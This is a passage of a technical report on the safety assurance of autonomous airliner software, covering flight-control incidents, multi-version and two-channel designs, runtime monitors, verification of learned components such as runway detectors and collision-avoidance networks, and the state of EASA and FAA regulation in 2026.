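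One event in 28 million hours is a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, close to Rushby's estimate for aircraft software in general and about 36 times the limit for a catastrophic condition. The comparison is rough because nobody died. The designers had chosen a flawed method and the programmers had implemented it correctly, so tests against the specification would have passed unless a tester had thought of two spikes separated by that particular interval.

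The captain was already flying by hand when the nose dropped. Pulling back on the sidestick had no effect at first, but the captain was then able to level the aircraft. A smaller pitch-down followed less than three minutes after the first. The pilots could not clear the faults or tell whether there would be a third pitch-down, so they decided to land as soon as they could. They made an urgency call and diverted to Learmonth, an airfield on the coast of Western Australia. The ATSB records that they raised the call to a MAYDAY once they learned how badly people were hurt, and landed about an hour later. CAPA (2009), an aviation news service, reported that Airbus then changed the flight-control software on both types.

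The pilots could not have prevented the first pitch-down, but afterwards they had to recognise that most of the warnings were false, fly without an autopilot, find out what had happened in the cabin and choose an airport. On an autonomous airliner, software would have to do all this while receiving false data from one of its own sources.

### The A320 flight-control computers in 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was flying from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet, in smooth air and clear weather, when its nose dropped without a command and it lost about 100 feet. Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. These details come from the preliminary report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026) reproduces.

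This time the autopilot stayed on and corrected the dive. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigators (BEA), reports that the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds and probably occurred as control switched from one elevator aileron computer (ELAC) to the other. Each A320 has two of these computers, which move the surfaces that control pitch and roll. JetBlue's engineers traced the event to the second ELAC and replaced it, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*.

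Twenty-nine days after the flight, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data needed by the flight controls. The problem affected computers running a recent software version, L104. European and American regulators issued emergency orders the same day. Airlines had to return each affected aircraft to the previous version, L103+, before it carried passengers again. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and by 1 December fewer than 100 still needed the change, according to an update from Airbus (2025). The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that the repair took about three hours of work per aircraft in the United States.

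The FAA said the fault could move the elevator far enough to overload the aircraft's structure and prevent "continued safe flight and landing". American rules use those words to define a catastrophic failure condition, the most serious kind. The fault had still passed through the whole approval process and into airline service.

Daniels (2026), who helped to write DO-178C, explains in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* how a software change can make an aircraft vulnerable to radiation. A single high-energy particle can flip one bit in a computer's memory or processor. Airliners typically use memory that corrects its own errors, but this does not protect the processor's internal storage, so designers compare the outputs of several computers as well. On the landing gear of the Airbus A380, Daniels and colleagues also kept three copies of all critical data so that the program could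 detect and restore a corrupted copy. Daniels guesses that L104 added a function that no other channel checked and that its software lacked enough protection of this kind.

The cause is still unsettled. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), the current European order, calls the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor". Passengers suing JetBlue and Airbus dispute the radiation explanation. In AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*, their lawyers point to the switch between computers and allege that JetBlue already knew of a recurring problem with it. The two accounts may be compatible, since a flipped bit could cause one computer to fail and hand over to the other one.

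If Airbus is right, the event combined two kinds of failure that safety analysis treats separately. The particle struck one computer at random, as a worn-out part might fail, but the strike was dangerous because of a design fault in every aircraft with the new software. A fault tree that included only random failures would have made the redundant computers look safer than they were.

### Several programs instead of one

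Copies of a program share its faults, so some designers use different programs. Separate teams write versions from the same specification, and a voter passes on whatever answer at least two of three versions give. Butler and Finelli show why this looks so promising. If each version fails on one input in a million (p = 10⁻⁶) and the versions fail independently, the chance that at least two fail on the same input is

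3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹².

At one input per second, this comes to about 10⁻⁸ per hour. A flight-control computer that handles ten inputs a second would need versions that each fail on no more than about one input in 10 million to reach 10⁻⁹ per hour. Testers could show that with 95% confidence by running each version for about five weeks without a failure. That is practical, whereas a direct test of the complete system would take more than 300,000 years.

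All of this depends on the parts failing independently. Butler and Finelli calculate that, without independence, the system in their example could have anywhere from zero to about a 1% chance of failing in an hour. Hardware failures follow physical laws, and engineers can make them more independent by separating the parts and giving them different power supplies. But programming errors come from human reasoning, and people who work from the same specification may misread the same sentence or overlook the same awkward case.

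The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that versions fail independently by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of inputs. If failures had been independent, two such versions would have failed together on about one input in 2 million. Joint failures were far more common than they would have been under independence, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption with 99% confidence. Other researchers confirmed the result.

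Using different versions can still be worthwhile. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, point out that voting among three versions brought considerable benefits on average even in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Some aircraft flight controls and railway signals that use diverse versions have also proved very reliable in long service. But engineers have no way to calculate how much a particular set of versions has improved reliability.

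They might hope to measure the dependence between versions and allow for it, but an amount too small to detect is enough to invalidate the calculation. Butler and Finelli give two examples, shown here with the chance that the test would reveal nothing.

| Failure rate of each version (per hour) | True rate of joint failures (per hour) | Length of test | Chance of seeing no joint failure | Rate claimed by assuming independence |
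|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 1 year | 92% | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | 100 years | 92% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

In both cases the versions would probably pass the test, and the analyst would then claim a failure rate more than 300 times too low. This is because the probability that two versions fail together adds in full to the system's failure probability. To show that the system meets the target, testers would have to show that joint failures are rare enough to meet it, which takes as much testing as treating the whole system as a single black box. An experiment can therefore prove that versions that fail often are dependent, as Knight and Leveson's did, but it can never confirm that very reliable versions are independent.

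### A complex channel with a simple backup

Littlewood and Rushby found a two-channel design that lets assessors multiply two small probabilities without assuming that the two channels' programs fail independently. One channel does the full job and is too complex for anyone to believe it is perfect. The other does only what safety requires and is simple enough that it may well be perfect. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same occasion.

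There are two cases to consider. If the simple channel is perfect, the system never fails. If it is imperfect, the worst possibility is that it fails every time the complex one does, so the system fails as often as the complex channel alone. Combining the cases gives

P(system fails) ≤ P(complex channel fails) × P(simple channel is imperfect).

The probabilities can be multiplied because imperfection is a permanent property of the simple channel, not an event on particular flights. The chance that the complex channel fails on any given occasion does not depend on whether the simple channel contains a fault.

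Suppose the complex channel fails once in 100,000 hours, which 100 test aircraft could support with a year of failure-free flying, and the simple channel has a one in 10,000 chance of being imperfect. The bound is then 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹ per hour. One in 10,000 is also Rushby's rough figure for Level A software, so it is not an unreasonable hope for a small, simple program. But a chance of imperfection differs from an ordinary failure rate. The simple channel is most likely perfect, in which case the system never fails, but if it is imperfect, the aircraft could crash once in 100,000 hours until someone grounded it.

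The result applies only if the simple channel can keep the aircraft safe by itself, its output takes effect when the complex channel is wrong, and the requirements are right. Burns and Littlewood apply the result to whether computers finish their calculations on time, and they assume that the deadlines are short enough for safe flight. If the deadlines were too long, both channels could meet them and the aircraft could still become unstable.

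The hardest condition concerns the two probabilities. Nobody knows them exactly, so an expert has to estimate them, and the same doubt may affect both estimates. For example, there might be a 1% chance that a requirement shared by both channels is wrong.

| | Complex channel's failure probability | Chance that the simple channel is imperfect | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement right (99%) | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
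| Requirement wrong (1%) | 10⁻⁴ | 1 | 10⁻⁴ |
| Average | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁶ |

An expert who multiplied the two averages would get 2 × 10⁻⁸, but the correct average of the products is 10⁻⁶, fifty times higher. Burns and Littlewood argue that engineers can keep the doubts about timing separate by measuring one channel's running times and deriving the other's by analysis. For an autonomous airliner, whose requirements would be new and perhaps incomplete, a shared doubt of 1% might be optimistic.

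### What a mathematical proof covers

Proof is the strongest evidence that a simple channel is perfect. Engineers express the program and the desired property mathematically, and a software tool checks whether the property holds for every possible input. Exhaustive testing is impractical because there are too many cases to run, but a proof covers them all at once, just as algebra shows that (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² without trying any numbers.

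If an engineer tried to prove that the traffic-warning program described earlier never divides by zero, the proof would fail immediately, and a typical tool would report two equal speeds as the counterexample. Once the programmer added a check for equal speeds, the proof would succeed for all speeds, including those nobody would have thought to test. But the program would still give the false warning about an aircraft pulling away until somebody stated a property that ruled it out.

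A proof covers only the properties that engineers write down, and most failures of flight software came from wrong requirements. Rushby wants engineers to apply proof tools earlier, to the requirements. The avionics maker Rockwell Collins reported benefits from automatically checking whether its software requirements satisfied certain safety properties. Such checks can expose contradictions and unsafe combinations, but someone still has to think of the properties. This is harder for components that learn from data, because they often lack detailed requirements from which to derive those properties.

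A proof is also about a model of the machine, which may differ from the real one. Burns and Littlewood mention that a processor manual may give the wrong delay for an instruction, or that an analysis may not fully describe how the processor guesses which instruction comes next. A timing proof based on either could be mathematically valid but wrong about the aircraft. Likewise, a proof that assumed memory never changes on its own would not have covered a flipped bit in an A320. DO-178C's supplement on proof requires the model to err on the safe side and the tool's method to be sound, so that any mistakes are false alarms rather than missed faults. Littlewood and Strigini would like a record of how often "proved" properties later turn out to be false, which would help engineers quantify the remaining doubt, but nobody keeps one.

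### Monitoring the aircraft as it flies

A runtime monitor checks a complex system during operation. It compares each command the system outputs, such as a new heading or an instruction to pitch the nose down, with a short list of safety rules. If a command breaks a rule, the monitor raises an alarm, and the other systems ignore the complex system's output and use a fallback. The aircraft loses the complex system's function, which designers can plan for, instead of carrying out a dangerous command.

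Checking a decision is usually much easier than making it. Choosing a route through a line of thunderstorms is difficult, but checking that a proposed route stays above the mountains and within range of an airport is fairly simple. The monitor can also apply the safety requirements of the whole aircraft instead of the detailed software requirements, which tend to contain the errors. Rushby suggests translating the rules in aviation handbooks into logic that a computer can check, and having the industry and regulators maintain them together. He describes this as a research proposal and warns that earlier attempts to put expert knowledge into rules had encountered difficulties.

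The two-channel result also applies to monitors, with the monitor as the simple channel. The rate of undetected dangerous actions is at most the complex system's failure rate times the chance that the monitor is imperfect. But a monitor can miss a dangerous action if its data are false. On Qantas Flight 72, a monitor that read the same false angle of attack at the same moment would have allowed the nose-down command. A rule against pitching down sharply in the cruise would have blocked the command, but it would also block the correct response to a real stall. Rushby suggests that monitors could share sensors with the main system but interpret the data separately, using simpler methods.

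False alarms are dangerous as well as annoying, because each one takes a working system out of use. Let the complex system fail at a rate λ per hour and the monitor raise false alarms at a rate a. Let m be the chance that the monitor is imperfect, and q the chance that the fallback fails when needed. The rate of catastrophes is then at most about

λm + (λ + a)q.

With λ = 10⁻⁵ and m = 10⁻⁴, the first term is 10⁻⁹. If the monitor raises a false alarm once in 10,000 hours and the fallback fails once in 10,000 uses, the second term is 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, mostly because of the false alarms. To bring that term down to about 10⁻⁹, the fallback would have to fail no more than once in 100,000 uses.

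### A fallback when the aircraft cannot stop

A self-driving car can usually brake and pull over, and a reactor protection system can shut the reactor down. Rushby thinks simple obstacle monitors would have prevented three fatal crashes, two involving Teslas and one involving an Uber test car. Those monitors would have needed to do little more than brake. An airliner at cruising height has no comparable safe state. Its fallback system has to keep it flying, take it to an airport and land it, which might take three hours on an ocean crossing. If that system failed once in 100,000 hours, its chance of failing in those three hours would be 3 × 10⁻⁵, three times the limit in the example above, not counting the added risk of the landing.

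On today's airliners, the crew is the usual fallback. Without pilots, automation would have to continue through contradictory sensor readings and unforeseen situations, sometimes with no truly safe option. Rushby's example is Air France Flight 447, an A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after it lost reliable airspeed readings. Pilots in that situation are told to hold a known pitch and thrust, and a computer could do the same or better.

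Certification has no established place for such a last-resort mode. Manufacturers usually have to show that a system is safe, not that it makes the best of an unsafe situation. Rushby warns that manufacturers might use the mode to excuse a weak main system, and that it might switch on during a normal flight. If a false alarm on final approach made the computer hold pitch and thrust, it could cause an accident.

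Designers also face a conflict between making the fallback simple and making it capable. A program that only holds the wings level might be perfect, but it cannot land. One that can descend through cloud, avoid other traffic, use a damaged aircraft's remaining controls and land at an unfamiliar airport needs much of the complexity of the system it replaces, which weakens the case that it is perfect. A manufacturer could ease the conflict by narrowing the operating domain, for instance to routes that stay within reach of airports where a fairly simple system could land the aircraft.

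Some of a pilot's judgments may be easier to check than to automate. Captains who disagree about the best diversion airport would still agree that the runway must be long enough, the fuel must last and the weather must be within limits. A simple monitor could check those conditions even if no one could specify the best choice, provided its fuel readings and weather reports were accurate.

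## Judging components that learned from data

An aircraft without pilots must detect the runway, read signs and recognise other traffic. Nobody knows how to write rules that pick out a runway in every kind of light and weather, so engineers use machine learning. They give a program thousands of labelled images, and an algorithm adjusts the program's parameters until its answers match the labels. Engineers can measure how often the learned component is right, but they can't check it the way they check other flight software. So far, researchers have set targets for such components no stricter than about one failure in 10,000 uses, and regulators do not yet accept these components where a failure would be catastrophic.

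### Requirements that lead to no line of code

Under DO-178C, engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. In the traffic-warning program described earlier, the figure of 60 seconds appears in both the requirement and the second line of the program. If engineers trained a neural network to give the same warning, the number 60 might not appear anywhere in it. The network's code only multiplies, adds and applies a few simple functions. Its behaviour comes from its parameters, which may number in the millions.

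Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, point out that nobody derives learned parameters from physics or from a requirement. Engineers would have to trace the training data to a requirement in order to trace a parameter to it. Structural coverage doesn't help either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, note that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

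Aviation engineers don't assign a failure rate to ordinary software, but they may have to assign one to learned components. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) expects regulators to require a limit on these components' failure probability as well as a design assurance level. Engineers, who now rely on evidence that software was developed carefully, would then have to show by measurement that a learned component meets the limit.

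### The same image gives the same answer

A fixed network is usually deterministic. Its parameters don't change after training, so the same image produces the same answer every time, whether right or wrong. Yet people often say that learned software is unpredictable because it is random. Even EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of a committee writing a standard for such software, describes AI as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities".

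Some systems are exceptions because they keep learning in service or are designed to choose at random among possible answers. Parallel processing and rounding the parameters to fit an aircraft's computer can also cause small differences. Durand and colleagues therefore run the final tests on the converted network rather than the version the developers trained.

The real difficulty is that nobody can list in advance the images that a network will get wrong. A small change in the pixels can change the answer completely, even if a person would see no difference. The mistakes behave like design faults that particular inputs trigger, and Pai defines the failure probability accordingly:

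P(failure) = the sum, over all inputs the network gets wrong, of the probability of meeting that input.

The probability of failure depends on the operational profile, because the randomness comes from which inputs the aircraft encounters. A network that fails whenever a low sun reflects off a wet runway will fail more often on evening flights into a rainy airport with a west-facing runway.

### What a million correct images show

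Suppose a network classifies a million independent test images without an error. By the 3/T rule, its error rate is below

3 ÷ 1,000,000 = 3 × 10⁻⁶ per image,

with 95% confidence. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour, so the limit per flight hour is

3 × 10⁻⁶ × 36,000 ≈ 0.1 errors.

The test therefore cannot rule out an error about every nine hours. To lower that limit to one error in a billion hours, engineers would need about 108 trillion independent images.

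One wrong answer need not endanger the aircraft, because the software can wait for several images to agree. If it acted only on errors that occurred in two successive images, and errors were independent, the limit would fall to

(3 × 10⁻⁶)² × 36,000 ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

But images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so if the network misreads one, it will probably misread the next. If every error lasted for at least two images, waiting for the second image would not prevent any of them.

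Similar images also weaken the test. A million images are only 28 hours of video. If they came from 1,000 approaches, the test would have sampled only 1,000 combinations of runway, weather and light. If each approach counts as one trial, a test with no failures would support only the claim that the system fails on no more than three in 1,000 approaches.

Additional sensors help most when they fail for different reasons than the camera does. A second camera adds little in fog, but satellite navigation can reveal that the first camera has detected the wrong runway. Suppose the camera gives wrong guidance on three approaches in 1,000, and the satellite check independently misses one such error in 10,000. Undetected camera errors then occur at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ per approach. A runtime monitor can also reject a detected runway if its shape is impossible or it jumps sideways between images.

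None of this evidence covers conditions missing from the test data, such as a snow-covered runway. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) address this problem by calculating both the chance that the system behaves safely if conditions match those already studied and the chance that a new environment matches them. They tried the method on simulations of a waypoint-following task and a car climbing a hill, so it still has to be shown to work for aircraft.

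### Reading signs on a taxiway

Pai examines the effect of combining images for an emergency-braking system. The system uses a camera to detect "No Entry" signs as the aircraft taxis and warns the pilots if they are approaching one. The pilots also watch for signs, so losing the warning counts as a minor failure condition, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. Pai divides that allowance among the parts of the system and gives the sign detector a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per taxi.

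The detector has to work quickly. An aircraft taxiing at 30 knots travels about 46 metres during the three seconds allowed for the pilot to react, then needs about 20 metres to brake. If the detector must detect the sign from 85 metres away, that leaves 19 metres for detection, or 1.2 seconds, which is enough for 12 images. The software confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of them.

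It therefore misses the sign if the network fails on seven or more images. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, independently, the chance of this is

P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. For p = 0.1 the answer is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit. The system reaches the limit at p ≈ 0.124. On this calculation, a network that misses a sign in one image out of ten is good enough for a system that may miss only one sign in 5,000.

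But the 12 images show the same sign in the same light, so they are not independent. Pai acknowledges this, and says that the formula can be used to set requirements but not to verify that the system meets them. Suppose that glare or dirt makes one sign in 100 invisible to the network in all 12 images, and that the network misses the other signs in 9.1% of images. Its average miss rate is

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.091 ≈ 0.1,

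which meets the requirement for single images. Yet the system misses at least one sign in 100, or fifty times as many as the limit allows.

Pai also calculates that engineers need at least 26,393 independent test images to have at most a one-in-1,000 chance that the measured miss rate is off by more than 0.012. This would check the error rate for single images. Checking the limit on missed signs directly would require about 15,000 independent approaches to a sign without a miss, according to the 3/T rule. That test is large but feasible because the limit is lenient.

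The calculation also leaves out false alarms, and assumes that nothing else at the airport looks like a "No Entry" sign.

### Finding the runway by camera

Durand and colleagues applied a different method to a runway detector at Xwing, a company developing an autonomous cargo aircraft. A network finds the four corners of the runway in each image. Conventional software then calculates the aircraft's position from the corners, tracks them across images and checks that they are plausible. Other aircraft systems compare the result with satellite and radio guidance. Because of these layers, a missed runway was classified in the safety analysis as a major failure condition, with one allowed per 10,000 approaches.

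The developers trained the network on 23,442 images from 45 flights and on 5,000 synthetic images. They used another 4,067 images from ten flights to choose the best version. The final test used 3,488 images from nine flights, and the developers were not allowed to see these images. No landing contributed images to both training and testing.

The training data were meant to include every runway the aircraft was expected to use. Memorising training examples is normally a defect in a network, but it makes sense here because the aircraft will return to the same runways. However, relying on memorisation narrows the operating domain and doesn't protect against new paint, roadworks or unfamiliar weather.

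Nine flights are too few to show a failure rate as low as one in 10,000. Even if the detector worked perfectly on one approach from each flight, the results would rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 28%. Durand and colleagues therefore estimated the rate by simulation. Their algorithm tests the detector under selected conditions and builds an approximate map of where it fails. It then uses importance sampling to estimate the failure rate from the map and the frequency of each condition.

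In their demonstration, Durand and colleagues varied only the distance to the runway and the angle of the approach. They deliberately stopped the algorithm early, after 33 iterations, and it estimated a failure probability of 5.8 × 10⁻³ per approach, 58 times the limit. They did this to show what a manufacturer could do next. One option was to use the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway, where they say it would meet the limit. Another system would then have to guide the aircraft to that point.

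A real assessment would also have to vary the weather, the time of day, the aircraft's roll angle and the airport. Each added variable gives the algorithm more conditions to explore, and it could miss a small region of failures between the conditions it tried.

### Proofs about collision-avoidance networks

For some small networks, engineers can prove what the output will be over a whole range of inputs. The best-known examples are networks for ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. A typical proof might show that the network will never output a turn command if the other aircraft is far away and moving farther off.

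These proofs rely on the simple arithmetic that many networks use. Each artificial neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Once a tool assumes which neurons are passing on zero, the network reduces to linear equations, which the tool can check exactly. But a network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns of zero and nonzero neurons, or about 10⁹⁰. That is too many to check one by one, so tools try to rule out large groups of patterns at once.

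Durand and colleagues report that researchers successfully applied two such tools, Reluplex and Marabou, to ACAS Xu. Collision avoidance suits this method because its inputs are a few physical quantities, such as distance, direction and speed, so an engineer can describe "far away and moving farther off" as ranges of those quantities. But a proof about one output does not show that two aircraft will miss each other. That also depends on later instructions, how the aircraft responds to them and what the other aircraft does.

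Proofs about camera networks are much harder. The input may be a million pixel values, and nobody can write down which combinations of them show a runway. Most tools instead prove that a small amount of noise in the pixels won't change the network's answer, which doesn't cover changes in brightness or in the apparent size of the runway. Durand and colleagues say these tools are also too slow for the networks that real aircraft need. Their reason for treating the runway detector as a black box, however, was that network designs are too numerous and change too quickly for anyone to certify each one.

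### Covering an operating domain

Where proof is impractical, engineers have to show that their test data cover the operating domain. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects the data to be complete, with no important conditions missing, and representative, with each condition appearing about as often as it should. In 2026, researchers at the German Aerospace Center published a method for checking each property, using simplified collision-avoidance networks based on ACAS X.

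Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, checked completeness for a network that tells pilots to climb or descend. They divided its five inputs into ranges:

| Input | Number of ranges |
|---|---|
| Difference in height | 100 |
| Own climb or descent rate | 32 |
| Other aircraft's climb or descent rate | 32 |
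| Time to closest approach | 60 |
| Previous instruction | 9 |

This gives 55,296,000 combinations. They reduced the number to 192,000 by assuming that the other aircraft flew level and by ignoring the previous instruction. They then removed combinations they judged could not lead to a near miss. With ten seconds left, for example, an aircraft changing height at the maximum 3,200 feet per minute can close a gap of 533 feet. If a near miss means coming within 100 feet, a gap of more than 633 feet is safe. They also removed combinations in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. That left 76,416 combinations, 60% fewer than the 192,000.

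Their 1.97 million rows of simulation data, collected for other purposes, covered 2,001 of these combinations, or 2.62%. The method also lists the missing combinations so engineers can simulate them next. But a combination counts as covered once it has one data point, even if the network's instruction was wrong.

Stefani and colleagues say that the reduction keeps every safety-relevant combination, but that holds only while the other aircraft flies level. The earlier searches of ACAS X found failures in which a pilot suddenly climbed or dived towards passing traffic. Leaving out aircraft that are moving apart could also hide errors in which the network directs one of them to turn back.

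*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, August 2026), the second study, checked whether similar data were representative. It compared the data for each input with the distribution that experts expected, using two measures that are both zero for a perfect match. Kullback–Leibler divergence rises sharply when the data contain few examples of a condition that should be common. Cramér's V is based on the squared differences between actual and expected counts. The researchers rated the results using their own rules of thumb.

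| Input | Ranges containing data | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in height | 90% | 1.04 (fail) | 0.17 (good) |
| Own climb or descent rate | 64% | 1.55 (fail) | 0.24 (moderate) |
| Relative heading | 95% | 1.16 (fail) | 0.56 (fail) |
| Time to closest approach (vertical system) | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.001 (excellent) |

The height data filled 90% of the ranges but were bunched within 500 feet of zero, while the experts expected a much wider spread. The data failed on one measure and scored well on the other, so the choice of measure could decide whether a manufacturer's data pass. EASA's guidance also suggests the chi-squared test, a standard check of whether data fit a distribution, but it was useless here because with so many rows it rejected even a nearly perfect match.

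### Approving a controller that learned to land

A network can also learn to fly the aircraft. In reinforcement learning, a controller practises in a simulator and an algorithm adjusts it to earn a higher score. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (Jiang and Yang, May 2026) proposes a rule for deciding when such a controller has passed enough tests, and tries it on a simplified two-dimensional lander with random disturbances. A landing counts as safe only if position, speed, pitch and ground contact are all within limits.

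The controller had to land safely at least 95% of the time. Jiang and Yang started with a prior that treated every success rate as equally likely, and updated it after each simulated landing. From the 30th landing on, they would approve the controller if the probability that it met the target reached 95%, reject it if that probability fell to 5%, and otherwise continue testing, up to 100 landings. With this prior, if the first n landings are all safe, the probability that the controller misses the target is 0.95ⁿ⁺¹, so a controller is approved if its first 58 landings are all safe.

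They tested 12 controllers, trained for different lengths of time with two standard algorithms called PPO and SAC. The table shows five of them.

| Controller | Safe landings | Probability of meeting the target | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 5 million training steps | 79.4% | below 0.0001 | Reject |
| PPO, 7 million | 94.1% | 0.24 | Continue testing |
| PPO, 8 million | 87.2% | 0.0005 | Reject |
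| PPO, 10 million | 95.7% | 0.57 | Continue testing |
| SAC, 2 million | 99.0% | 0.96 | Approve |

A tester who looked only at the success rate would have approved the PPO controller trained for 10 million steps, although the chance that it met the target was only slightly above 50%. The controller trained for seven million steps got worse after another million, so test results for one version are weak evidence about the next. If a manufacturer tests many versions and uses whichever passes, an inadequate one has more chances to pass by luck.

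The target allows one unsafe landing in 20, which is far too many for an airline. With the same prior and 95% probability, showing that a controller matches the airlines' record of one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights would take about 17 million safe landings in a row, in a simulator realistic enough to trust.

### What regulators accept at the end of 2026

EASA and the FAA are starting with uses far less critical than flying an airliner without pilots. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sorts AI systems by the role they leave to people. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention. EASA's guidance of March 2024 covers Levels 1 and 2, but an autonomous airliner would need a Level 3 system.

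Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, and only if training ends before the system enters service. It will not accept learned components at design assurance Levels A or B, where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. Xwing's runway detector, at Level C, falls within these limits, but a network with sole control of an airliner would not. EASA also will not lower a network's assurance level merely because the network is a small part of a larger system.

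Two newer European documents are proposals. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, draft specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. It planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply them to particular areas, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of its next guidance, which adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems, including operations with no person present. Comments closed on 12 August.

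The FAA's 2024 roadmap is more gradual. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its approach as learning from individual applications before writing general standards. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed in service, from "learning" systems, which keep changing, and limits the first approvals to learned systems. It also favours starting with low-risk functions and with drones, cargo flights and experimental aircraft.

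One early case is a small network from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilots, replacing a calculation that needs more computing power. Because the pilots can ignore its advice, it needs only Level D assurance. The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would be acceptable and recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, which is how the FAA usually settles questions that existing guidance does not answer.

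The industry standard is late. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for American and European aviation, have worked on it together since 2019, as ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025, they expected to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). By late October 2026 it was still a draft, and EUROCAE gave a target date of 31 December. A separate document on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

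## Weighing the accidents pilots prevent against those they cause

Even if regulators accepted every component of an autonomous airliner, they would still have to decide whether it was safer without pilots. Removing pilots improves safety only if the pilot-caused accidents that automation would avoid outnumber the accidents that pilots prevent and automation would not. Investigators study in detail the accidents pilots cause, but nobody counts the ones they prevent. If pilots save an aircraft even once in 100,000 flight hours, automation would have to save more than 99% of those aircraft to do as well.

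### The comparison in numbers

Suppose that automation meets a situation it cannot handle once in 10⁵ flight hours, and that pilots fail to recover one time in 100. Such situations then destroy aircraft at a rate of

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷ per hour.

If an airline removed the pilots and kept the same automation, the accident rate would be 10⁻⁵ per hour. The automation would have to improve a hundredfold just to make up for the missing pilots.

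Pilots also crash aircraft that are working properly, so the improvement need not be quite that large. The full comparison depends on four quantities:

- *c* is the rate of accidents that pilots cause or fail to prevent, and that the new automation would avoid.
- *s* is the rate at which pilots now save aircraft that would otherwise crash.
- *g* is the share of those rescues that the new automation would fail to make.
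- *n* is the rate of accidents that the new automation would cause by its own mistakes.

Removing the pilots reduces the number of accidents if

sg + n < c.

Accident records help estimate only *c*. Airlines have about 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ fatal accidents per flight hour. If pilots caused 60% of these and automation would avoid them all, *c* would be 4.5 × 10⁻⁸, or 6 × 10⁻⁸ if they caused 80%. The table shows the largest share of rescues that automation could miss without making flying more dangerous, generously assuming that it causes no accidents of its own.

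| Pilots save an aircraft once in | Pilots responsible for 60% of fatal accidents | Pilots responsible for 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 hours | 0.45% | 0.6% |
| 1 million hours | 4.5% | 6% |
| 10 million hours | 45% | 60% |

The choice between 60% and 80% matters much less than the rate of rescues, which nobody knows even to within a factor of ten.

### Human error in "up to 80%" of accidents

People who want to remove pilots often start from the share of accidents that involve human error. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a 2019 NASA study by Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, puts that share at up to 80% and attributes the figure to analyses of accident data. That is the top of a range, and "human error" can include mistakes by mechanics and air traffic controllers. *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, by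 Kramer, Etherington and colleagues, gives a narrower figure that is easier to trace. It states that the flight crew was a causal factor in over 60% of fatal accidents to large transport aircraft. Its source is a paper that Li and colleagues published in January 2001, so the accidents are more than 25 years old.

Holbrook and colleagues describe how Uber, when planning an air taxi service, noted that pilot error was a leading cause of deaths and concluded that operators should move to full autonomy as quickly as possible. The conclusion does not follow, because the share of accidents that pilots cause does not show how often they cause them. Suppose that pilots cause 60 of every 100 accidents and faulty equipment causes the other 40. If engineers then prevent 30 of the equipment accidents, the pilots' share rises to 86%, even though pilots cause no more accidents than before.

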